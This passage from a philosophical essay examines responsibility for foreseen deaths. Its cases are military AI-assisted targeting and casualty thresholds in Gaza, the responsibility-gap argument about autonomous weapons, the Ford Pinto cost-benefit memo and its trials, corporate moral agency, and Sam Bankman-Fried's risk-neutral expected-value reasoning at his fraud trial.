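The generals who set the limit of 20 can explain why they did so. A senior officer told The New York Times that they believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. This resembles Walzer's argument from supreme emergency, although Walzer was defending deliberate attacks on civilians. An emergency justifies exceptional rules only while it lasts, so the generals also need to explain why the limits stayed so high after the threat of invasion had receded. When many officers are given such an allowance, some will use all of it, which weakens any defence that none of them had to. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

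The people who built the list, and those who adopted it, answer for different mistakes. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. A limit on bystander deaths does not count these people, because officers treat the death of anyone on the list as a military gain. Suppose a strike will kill a listed man and 20 bystanders, and there is a 10% chance that he is a civilian. Accounting for that chance raises the expected number of civilian deaths only from 20 to 20.1 and lowers the expected military gain by a tenth, even though in one such strike in ten all 21 of the dead are civilians and the army gains nothing.

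The officer who approves a strike may have set neither threshold. In the text that Green Social Thought reprinted, one of +972's sources said they had personally authorised bombing "hundreds" of private homes. Ynet reports that another told the Guardian the machine worked objectively, "making it easier on us". That officer seems to have felt less responsible because a program chose the names, but a program's lack of emotion is no evidence that its choices are right. Officers could refuse to approve a strike on a man they had not checked, and their knowledge of how little they had checked counts against them. Five officers told The New York Times that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. That pressure partly excuses the officers, and their superiors must answer for the hurry.

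So each person answers for a different contribution, as in Thompson's problem of many hands. A further difficulty arises if the program made part of the choice, because no person contributed that part.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, argued in 2004 that machines which learn from experience create a responsibility gap. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine changes its own rules as it learns, neither of them can predict or control its behaviour, so it would be unjust to blame them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons that choose their own targets. Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

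1. A person is responsible for a death only if they could foresee and control what led to it.
2. When a learning machine selects a target, nobody can foresee or control its selection.
3. So no person is responsible for the deaths that follow.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. It is wrong to wage war by means that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.
6. So it is wrong to use such machines to select targets in war.

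Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be to blame. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose its target, and the more freedom the weapon has, the less fair it seems to blame the commander. Sparrow rules out the machine because nobody could punish it, a claim that needs separate treatment. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and nobody can fully blame.

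### Commanders, control and volunteers

The simplest reply is that the commander remains responsible. Lyngaas notes that the law already holds commanders responsible for decisions about lethal targets and their consequences, and Human Rights Watch says that a system's owners, developers and users ultimately bear responsibility for how people use it. A legal rule cannot refute Sparrow on its own, because his argument is about moral responsibility. A better reply is that someone who knows a weapon is unpredictable and uses it anyway has chosen to take that risk with other people's lives. Sparrow's commander made that choice when he let the weapon select the target.

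Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the real problem is a gap in control. In their view, some harms from machines are blameless accidents, and people can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the others. They focus instead on whether the machine is safe enough. They want it to imitate guidance control, the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require of people, and say there is a control gap when its risks are higher than morality allows. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* makes the related practical point that the present kind of human oversight cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed. Focusing on control directs attention to preventing deaths, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision to the people who bear it.

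Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A general can take on what Watson calls accountability in this way, by promising to explain every death, compensate the families and resign if there are too many. The promise also gives him a reason to insist on better checks. But he cannot take on what Watson calls attributability, because a promise cannot make him guilty of something he could neither foresee nor prevent, just as serving another man's prison sentence would not make him guilty of that man's crime.

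An agent may be responsible for a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for a bad outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an agent responsible for a bad outcome if the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish in a river. Factory A acts first and dumps its load, after which Factory B can no longer save the fish. A could not have been sure of saving them either, since B might have dumped its own load, so by this definition neither is responsible. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for killing them if it had then dumped its load. A is therefore responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

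One proof shows that if a fixed number of agents each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at some level. The proof treats every agent alike, so if one of them is a machine, the responsible agent may not be a person. Its definition of responsibility also ignores what the agents knew. Even so, the definition fits a commander whose rules leave officers no time to check a name. If he had allowed an hour for each name, an officer who approved the wrong man would have had to answer for it. By allowing only seconds, the commander weakened the officer's responsibility and increased his own.

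### When someone chose the threshold

Premise 2 fails for deaths that a chosen threshold permits. A general who allows 20 civilian deaths per strike can foresee that many strikes will kill civilians, and he can control how many die by choosing a lower number. The same is true of an officer who adopts a list knowing that a tenth of it is wrong. Neither can foresee who will die, and Sparrow could say that the machine still makes the particular selection. But nobody would excuse someone who poisoned one bottle in a thousand and sent them all to a shop because he couldn't foresee who would drink it. Premise 1 is plausible only if it is enough to foresee that people will die, without knowing who.

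This makes the general answerable, though not necessarily blameworthy. He may have a good justification for the limit, and if so he should be able to give it. His position would be the same if clerks had compiled the list by hand, because he would still have decided how many bystanders could die for each name on it.

Deaths beyond the threshold are a harder case. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City and said it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, but relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Officers often estimated how many people were in a building by assuming that its residents had left at the same rate as the neighbourhood, which they judged from phone use. If 80% of the neighbourhood had left, this method would have given an estimate of about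 three people in the house, below even the army's pre-war limit of five.

An officer who trusted such an estimate would not have foreseen 42 deaths, and if nobody could have foreseen them, premise 2 would hold. But the formula depended on people being able to charge their phones, and Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. It also did not account for families crowding together in wartime. The army rarely counted civilian deaths after a strike, according to 11 officers involved in choosing targets, so it had little chance of finding out how wrong the formula was. The officer who approved the strike may have a partial excuse, but the people who adopted the formula and did not test it have a much weaker one.

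## The Ford Pinto and how calculated deaths are judged

Companies also estimate how many people their decisions will kill. In 1973 two analysts at the Ford Motor Company, Grush and Saunby, compared the cost of making vehicles leak less fuel in accidents with the value of the lives this would save. Their memo became notorious because critics misread it as proof that, to save $11 a car, Ford had let people burn in the Pinto, a small car it built from 1970 to 1980. However, a jury and an appeal court did condemn Ford for similar reasoning.

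### The sum in the memo

Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints the calculation. The table adds the subtotals.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
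| Modifying cars and light trucks | 12,500,000 | $11 | $137.50 million |

The memo's arithmetic is correct, apart from some rounding. It puts the cost of the modification at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million, so the modification would have cost nearly three times what it was worth. An optimiser that accepted these figures would not have modified the vehicles.

The answer depends heavily on valuing each death at $200,000. At about $690,000 or more, the same modification would have been worth its cost. That threshold is roughly $5 million in today's money, and the US Department of Transportation now values a life saved at more than $13 million. By that standard, Ford's own estimates of deaths and costs would have supported the change.

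Ford took its figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, which in 1972 had put the cost to society of a road death at $200,725. About $173,000 of this was lost production, and $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. The figure therefore mainly measured the loss to the economy and included little for the victim's own loss. Regulators later based their figures on how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which gives far higher values.

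### What the memo was for

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the case famous. It claimed that Ford's engineers had discovered before production that rear-end collisions would easily rupture the fuel system, and that executives went ahead because the factory machinery was ready. It also estimated that 500 people had burned to death in Pinto crashes they would otherwise have survived, and called that figure conservative. Many readers concluded that Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of compensating its victims. An EBSCO reference entry still describes the $50 million as the cost of potential lawsuits.

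Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the complaint about the Pinto was that it caught fire when hit from behind. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States. The $49.5 million measured losses to society and did not include Ford's legal bills. Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA to argue against a proposed safety rule. The Pinto had gone into production three years earlier, so the memo cannot explain its design.

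Schwartz also disputed the death toll. NHTSA had found that 27 people died in rear-end Pinto crashes with fires between 1970 and mid-1977, but it did not establish how many would have survived without the fire. In 1975–76 Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on the road and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with fire. But when only deaths in rear-end fires were counted, the Pinto did somewhat worse than other small cars. Schwartz thought this difference mattered legally, though he did not think it made the car a firetrap.

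Since the price came from the government, Ford could fairly deny that it had invented a low price for its customers' lives. It could say that it had only applied someone else's threshold, much as an officer applies a casualty limit set by his generals. But nobody had ordered Ford to treat the figure as the full value of a life, and Ford relied on it in a document meant to defeat a safety rule. Anyone at Ford who thought the figure too low could have argued for a higher one.

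### The Grimshaw trial

In May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. The car stalled, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. Fuel sprayed from the punctured tank and caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body. In 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Gray's family received about $560,000. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and both sides appealed.

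The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) upheld the reduced award. In Ford's tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour had punctured the Pinto's tank. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space behind the tank would together have cost $15.30 a car, and would have kept the tank safe if a car like the one that hit Gray had struck the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Engineers had sent the test results up the chain of command to the executives who approved the car. The opinion is not a neutral history, because the judges had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side.

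To punish Ford, the jury had to find malice. Ford argued that malice means wanting to injure someone, and nobody who designed the Pinto wanted that. The court replied that malice includes "conscious disregard" of the probability that one's conduct will injure others. In 1979 the California Supreme Court had applied the same idea to drunk driving. A drunk driver usually hopes to get home without hitting anybody, but he may know the danger and set off anyway.

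The appeal judges wrote that Ford had put off correcting the defects by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". But the jury never saw the famous memo, because the trial judge had excluded it. Jurors heard Harley Copp, a former Ford executive in charge of crash testing, testify that the company weighed lives against savings. They also had a report from April 1971 which recommended that Ford wait until 1976 instead of 1974 to fit its cars with a protective layer around the fuel tank or a bladder inside it. Either would have cost $4 to $8 a car. The opinion gives the saving from this delay as $20.9 million, but the figure in the passage it quotes from the report is $10.9 million.

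The delay could not have harmed Gray, because Ford built her car in October 1971, before either date. The report is better evidence of what the managers knew. They knew the tanks were vulnerable and roughly what protection would cost, and they sold the car without it.

The court also explained why compensation was not enough. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a repair would cost a firm $20 million and that people harmed by the defect would win $15 million in compensation. A firm that maximises profit will pay the compensation and leave the defect in place. If it also expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, it will make the repair. The $3.5 million award was about 0.05% of Ford's net worth, so it could hardly have changed such a calculation by itself. But Ford faced more than a hundred similar lawsuits, and the judges counted possible awards in those cases as a reason not to raise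 this one.

### The acquittal in Indiana

In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in northern Indiana, and the resulting fire killed three teenage girls. A grand jury charged Ford with reckless homicide, the first homicide charge against an American company over a defective product. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes that Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac because local feeling in Elkhart might have prevented a fair one.

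The prosecutors had a much harder task than Grimshaw's lawyers. They had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and the charge covered only the 41 days between the start of a new state law and the crash. They argued that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars during those days. Ford had already announced a recall of 1.5 million vehicles that June, though its notice did not reach the girls' family until 1979. Ford's lawyers showed films of vans doing similar damage to other manufacturers' cars. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000.

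The two verdicts are compatible. The California jury judged the decision to sell the car in 1971 with a tank that had failed its tests, while the Indiana jury judged what Ford did over a few weeks in 1978. The Indiana acquittal is therefore weak evidence about whether Ford was right to sell the car.

### When the law does the same sum

Negligence law itself compares the cost of safety with expected harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to say whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if

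B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm. If an attendant costs $300 and removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected harm is $500, so the owner should hire the attendant. More generally, *P* is how much the precaution reduces the chance of the loss.

We can apply the formula to the Pinto by assuming that all 27 deaths NHTSA counted occurred in the 1.5 million vehicles Ford recalled, and that the $15.30 package would have prevented every one. At $200,000 per death, the deaths represent a loss of $3.60 a car, so Ford would not have been negligent to leave the package out. With 500 deaths, the loss would be about $67 a car, so leaving it out would have been negligent. If the count is 27, the package is worth its cost only if a death is valued at more than $850,000. Including burn injuries would lower that figure. People who agree about the law can therefore reach opposite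 verdicts on Ford if they accept different death counts or value a life differently.

A manufacturer that works out *B*, *P* and *L* before selling a car is asking the question a court may ask later. But the calculation also records that its managers expected people to die, which a jury may take as proof of conscious disregard. A manufacturer that never estimates the deaths has no such record, even though its customers may be in more danger.

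The Grimshaw opinion condemns Ford for balancing lives against profits, but it also describes a test that California's highest court had adopted in 1978, under which juries may weigh the cost of a safer design, among other factors. Under that test, a design that injures someone is defective unless the maker proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. Ford had asked the trial judge to tell the jury about these factors. The judge refused and told jurors to ask only whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The California Court of Appeal agreed with him, partly because Ford's proposed instruction left out the manufacturer's burden of proof.

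Part of the puzzle can be resolved by asking whose losses are counted. Hand's formula counts the victims' losses in full, while a firm that cares only about profit counts only what the victims can make it pay. If a $10 million repair would prevent $30 million of harm, but lawsuits would cost the firm only $5 million, Hand's formula requires the repair even though skipping it is more profitable. A firm that skips the repair for that reason deserves the court's criticism. The 1973 memo does not deserve it on this ground, because it counted losses to society.

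A judge could also use the formula to assess what a firm did without wanting its executives to think in those terms, just as Hooker recommends rules to people whose acts he would judge by consequences. This separation works badly for car makers, because they can always make a car a little safer for a little more money and have to stop somewhere. An engineer who refuses to compare costs with lives still has to choose where to stop, and he will know less about how many people his choice will kill.

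It seems fairer to punish a firm for how it acted on a calculation than for making one. A firm is no worse for having checked if an honest calculation, with a defensible price on life, shows that a repair is not worth its cost. If the calculation shows that the repair is worth making and the firm leaves it out, the calculation is excellent evidence against the firm. A firm that avoids calculating so that it can plead ignorance is like John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet, though John was only careless.

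### Experiments on people who weigh lives

Real jurors may not make these distinctions. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in "Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?" (2000) with nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about a car maker whose electrical system caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $400 on each of 40,000 cars. In some versions the company had not analysed the risk, while in others it had compared the cost with the value of the lives and decided against the change. Some of the companies that made this comparison valued a life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded each victim's family, and others used a government figure of $3 million.

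The mock jurors were more willing to punish companies that had done an analysis, and awarded higher punitive damages against them. The awards were highest against companies that had valued a life at $3 million. This is hard to explain if jurors were objecting to a low value on life, since these companies had used the highest value and would have paid for more safety. Viscusi attributes the result to anchoring. Jurors who have no idea how large an award should be start from a number in front of them, and a company that uses a larger number gives them a higher starting point.

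The mock jurors in his experiment may instead have been punishing the company for what it knew, since a company that has analysed a danger knows more about it than one that has not. To separate the effect of knowing about the deaths from the effect of weighing them, an experimenter would need to describe a company that knew exactly how many people would die and kept the old design without comparing the deaths with anything.

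In "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge someone who weighs a life against money. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned Robert if he chose the other needs, and they thought less of him if he saved Johnny after long thought than if he saved him at once. Other participants read that Robert had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, and they thought better of him if he found the choice hard and took a long time to make it.

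People want an administrator to think hard when he must choose between lives, but they take it as a bad sign if he has to think at all when choosing between a life and money. So they object to what is being weighed, not to weighing itself. Tetlock calls the comparison of lives with money a taboo trade-off. The taboo is easier to keep if nobody asks what the money would buy. The hospital could have spent it on equipment and doctors, which would probably have saved other patients, just as the NHS has less to spend on other care when it buys an expensive drug.

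In 2013, Eric Uhlmann, Luke Zhu and David Tannenbaum separated judgments of an act from judgments of the person who did it. In one of their studies, people thought it right to throw a dying man overboard to keep a lifeboat from sinking, but thought badly of the character of those who did it. In two others, an administrator refused to fund a child's expensive operation and instead bought equipment the hospital needed. Participants saw the decision as practical and morally praiseworthy, but judged that the administrator lacked empathy and had a worse moral character.

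These results suggest that people mainly punish the character they infer when someone weighs lives against money. The price put on a life seems to matter mostly because it gives jurors a number to start from. The inference is often sensible in private life. If a friend had to calculate whether to rescue me, I would doubt how much they cared about me. But the inference is a poor guide to the character of people who set safety standards, because their job requires weighing lives against money.

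### Humans and robots in the same dilemma

If people dislike what a calculation reveals about a person's character, they may mind the calculation less when a machine makes it. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in two online experiments in 2015, with 316 people in total. In the story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to hit a wall. A repairman, or in other versions an advanced repair robot, can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Some participants read that the agent switched the train, and others read that it did nothing.

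People were more likely to expect the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to switch the train, but blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing. They seem to have wanted the robot to act as a pure optimiser, while allowing the man to hold back.

In 2016 Malle's group repeated the study with pictures. Participants judged the robot differently from a human when it looked mechanical, but not when it looked like a person. This fits the explanation from character, because people may expect an agent with a human face to feel some horror at killing. In a 2021 study, American and Japanese participants both blamed a robot more than a human for failing to intervene.

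Experiments with 626 people, published by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues in 2023, gave different results. Participants judging a runaway trolley case blamed an AI system more than a human, whichever option it took. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push someone off a footbridge, they blamed whoever pushed, human or machine. The preference for optimising robots may therefore depend on how the agent has to kill.

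A military case suggests another reason for treating humans and machines differently. In a 2019 study, Malle and colleagues described a missile strike that would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. More than 80% of participants who were willing to judge thought the agent should launch, whichever agent was deciding. But their patterns of blame differed for humans and machines, apparently because they more readily pictured the pilot than a machine in a chain of command whose orders could justify the decision.

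All these participants were asked to judge agents that did not exist, and some refused. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI system in the missile study, and 51% about the drone. A high blame rating also shows only that people are willing to blame a robot, not that the robot is responsible.

### Whether a company can be to blame

The juries in both trials had to judge a company rather than a person or a machine. The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that companies can be responsible agents in their own right. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, with a chart of who reports to whom and rules for which decisions count as the company's. When employees act through this structure and in line with company policy, French says, the company has acted for reasons of its own. At Ford, engineers signed off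 their parts of the Pinto to supervisors, who signed off to their own superiors, until two vice-presidents and finally Lee Iacocca approved the whole car. On French's view, the approval was Ford's act as well as the executives'.

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, understands the options well enough to judge them, and controls which one it chooses. They also show that a group's judgment can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree to keep a car's design only if the risk of fire is small and the car meets the legal standard.

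| | Is the risk small? | Does the car meet the standard? | Keep the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and follows the answers, it keeps the design, although two of the three directors think it should change. List and Pettit argue that a group often has to reason this way to stay consistent over time. If the car then burns someone, each director has a partial excuse. Two opposed the design, and the third may have made an honest mistake about the risk. Unless people can blame the board as a body, part of the blame may fall on no one.

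This argument is persuasive about group judgment but less so about blame. The directors adopted the voting rule, and the two who disagreed could see its result and object. The case for blaming the group is stronger when its members inherited a procedure that no single person could have changed, which is common in a large company.

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, denies that companies are morally responsible. He argues that a company can act only through the bodies of human beings, so the people who carried out the act are to blame. He also worries that blaming the company lets these people escape blame. When a company is fined, shareholders and workers who had no part in the decision end up paying. Defenders of corporate responsibility can answer that governments also pay compensation with the money of blameless taxpayers, and that a company can do things no single manager can, such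 as recall 1.5 million cars.

John Danley objected to French in 1980 that a company resembles a machine more than a person. A company whose structure lets in only reasons about profit is a kind of optimiser with no view about whether profit should decide the matter, much like Frankfurt's wanton. But Copp testified that he had spoken up about safety throughout his career and that Ford forced him out for it in 1976, though Ford blamed his absences and poor work. He also said that two engineers had complained to him that management would not change the design if it cost money. If Copp was telling the truth, people at Ford recognised the moral reasons and managers overrode them, which makes the company more like a person ignoring their conscience than a machine that has none.

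Under California law, the appeal court could punish Ford for the malice of its managers without settling what a company is. It named two vice-presidents who had known about the tests. Ford argued that the two engineers had no power to change the design. The court answered that, if so, somebody above them had made the decision.

Dennis Gioia was Ford's recall coordinator from 1973 to 1975. He received some early reports of Pintos that had burned after low-speed crashes, and he voted with his colleagues not to recommend a recall. In a 1992 article, by then a professor of management, he explained that he had been following a routine of looking for failures that were frequent or had a traceable cause, and that he had not seen the decision as an ethical one. Ford may be to blame for a routine that left out what the fires did to people. But Gioia could have voted the other way, and he accepted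 that others could ask him why he had not.

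## Sam Bankman-Fried and expected value as a defence

Unlike Gioia, who said he had not seen the Pinto recall as an ethical decision, Sam Bankman-Fried had argued about ethics since his teens and talked openly about how he made choices. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' money on deposit, and controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Alameda had spent billions of dollars of the customers' money, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His lawyer had asked for mercy, arguing that he made decisions by mathematics and not out of malice, but the judge thought that this habit made him dangerous.

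### Double or nothing with the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who judged acts by the total happiness they produce. He described the utilitarian outlook in terms that would fit any optimiser: "you turn things into numbers, and you decide which number is the biggest".

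Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the second Earth would really double the value, and he asked how anyone could know the odds, but he agreed to treat the case as a hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might end up with "an enormously valuable existence". He never explicitly said that he would play, though his answers imply it.

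One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, compared with 1 for refusing, so a risk-neutral player accepts. If he wins, he stakes both Earths for the same reason.

| Rounds | Earths after winning every round | Chance of winning every round | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

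After ten rounds, anything survives in only about one case in 840. The average number of Earths is still above 1 because that one case contains 1,024 of them.

A player who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, since another round always adds 2% to the expected value. If the game has no last round, no plan has the highest expected value, because adding one more round improves any plan that stops. Someone who always takes the next bet is certain to lose everything eventually. A player who wants to keep anything must therefore choose a stopping point, and he cannot choose it by maximising expected value.

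### Risk-neutrality and risk aversion

An agent is risk-neutral about money if it values a gamble at its average payout. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average for more safety, for example by taking $400 for certain over an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. People can also have either attitude towards lives or whole worlds.

Economists usually attribute risk aversion to each further gain being worth less than the one before, which is why Arendt's gambler did well to keep his $10,000. Someone could refuse Cowen's game for the same reason and still maximise expected value. If a second Earth would add less than about 96% of the value of the first, playing is worth less than keeping the one Earth we have. But Bankman-Fried had a reason to value the second Earth as much as the first, because a Benthamite thinks a happy life counts the same however many others there are.

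The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may refuse even then. In her view, people can reasonably care about how a gamble spreads its results as well as how good each result is. Suppose a gamble gives at least a result worth L, and with probability *p* it gives a better one worth H. Buchak values it at

L + r(p) × (H − L)

where the function *r* expresses how much weight the person gives to the chance of the better result. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For that person, Cowen's game is worth 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52 Earths, and is not worth playing unless the chance of winning is above about 71%.

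The keeper's attitude to risk could also determine who dies at the dam. A risk-neutral keeper treats a 1% chance of 50,000 deaths as 500 deaths, but a risk-averse keeper with r(p) = p² treats it as 995. If the exchange ratio is k = 9, drowning the village counts as 900 deaths, so the risk-neutral keeper leaves the gates shut and the risk-averse keeper opens them.

One argument for risk-neutrality is that a trader who makes thousands of small, independent bets will almost certainly end up close to the average, so he will usually do better than a trader who turns down good bets out of caution. This reasoning suits a trading firm like Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had worked, but it doesn't apply to Cowen's game, because a player who loses once has nothing left to bet with.

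Decision theorists have a more general argument, having proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they maximised expected utility. These theorems do not require risk-neutrality about Earths or lives, since they allow a utility function on which the second Earth is worth very little. Buchak also rejects one of the conditions, roughly that a choice between two gambles should not depend on results they have in common. Her critics point out that someone who breaks this condition will sometimes turn down free information before making a choice. That is a real drawback of her view, but a willingness to risk everyone's life for an average gain of 2% seems to be a drawback of risk-neutrality too. A person can have good reasons for preferring one attitude, as an official can for choosing a threshold, but he cannot calculate which drawback is worse.

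### What the jury decided

In November 2023 a jury in New York found Bankman-Fried guilty of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Prosecutors said he had stolen $8 billion from FTX customers to cover losses at Alameda (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*). He admitted making mistakes but testified that he had never stolen funds. The appeal judges later found that the evidence proved he had reassured customers while moving billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

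The jury did not have to decide whether Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was reasonable. He was guilty of fraud because he had deceived people to get their money, which a very cautious person could also have done.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had been his girlfriend, told the jury that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and was comfortable with any risk that had a positive expected value (Guzman, 2024, *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*). She also described a version of Cowen's game, in which he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). A risk-neutral person would be indifferent to exactly that bet, because its expected value equals the value of the world as it is, and would need slightly better terms to prefer flipping the coin.

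### "Math in his head"

White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that at the sentencing hearing on 28 March 2024, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, called him an awkward math nerd who "speaks in expected value calculations". Reporters in court recorded Mukasey's best-known line differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer has him saying that Bankman-Fried doesn't decide "with malice in his heart" but "with math in his head", while Guzman leaves out malice and reports only that he doesn't decide with his heart. The Inquirer's version is probably closer, since White also describes the line as a contrast between malice and math.

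Mukasey was asking for a shorter sentence. The lack of malice could not have undone the conviction, because a person can defraud people without wishing them harm. Setting out to hurt people does seem worse than hurting them through a miscalculation, but a miscalculation does not account for Bankman-Fried telling customers that their money was safe while he was spending it. Mukasey's description might explain why Bankman-Fried thought the risk worth taking, but it does not excuse the lies.

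The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, found the line troubling, according to White, because it implied that Bankman-Fried would commit another fraud if he thought its expected value was high enough. Judge Lewis Kaplan largely agreed. He said "It's his nature" and described "the game" as weighing the downside of getting caught, discounted by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it.

Kaplan described a different calculation from the one Bankman-Fried had discussed with Cowen. A Benthamite has to count a customer's loss as fully as his own, and being caught matters only for its effects on everyone's welfare. The calculation Kaplan described compares the risk and gain to the person committing the fraud. Both use the same formula, with different utility functions. Kaplan inferred the self-interested calculation from Mukasey's plea and Ellison's testimony, and he also thought that Bankman-Fried's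 political donations were meant to increase his own influence. If Kaplan was right, the fraud is poor evidence about what an impartial utilitarian would do.

The threat of a longer sentence should deter a person who weighs the consequences of getting caught, but it has less effect if he thinks he will get away with it. If he puts his chance of being caught at 5%, he will go ahead unless the punishment is at least 19 times as bad as the gain is good. At 1%, it would have to be 99 times as bad. Courts can't keep lengthening sentences to match a defendant's overconfidence, so a judge who thinks him hard to deter may decide to imprison him to limit the damage he can do. In DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*, Kaplan says that the sentence was partly for "disabling him" for a significant period.

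Kaplan repeatedly mentioned the coin. Rowe (2024), writing in Fortune, thought Kaplan was struck most by Bankman-Fried's commitment to expected value instead of morality. Mock jurors in the Pinto experiments also held a calculation against the company that made it, but Kaplan used the coin to predict what Bankman-Fried might do next. It is weak evidence for that prediction, because people often accept things in a thought experiment that they would never do, and Bankman-Fried had questioned whether anyone could know the odds in Cowen's. Risk neutrality doesn't by itself make someone dangerous either, since a charity that funds whatever it expects to save the most lives is also risk-neutral. Kaplan had much better evidence in Bankman-Fried's use of his customers' money and in the lies Kaplan found he had told under oath.

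It is also hard to say how much Bankman-Fried's calculating added to his sentence. The federal guidelines called for life in prison, largely because Kaplan put the losses at $11 billion. The law capped the sentence at 110 years, and prosecutors asked for 40 to 50. The defence asked for six and a half, according to Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. Kaplan said the recommended terms were substantially greater than necessary. Kaplan's fear of another fraud was a reason for a longer sentence, but he did not say how many years it added.

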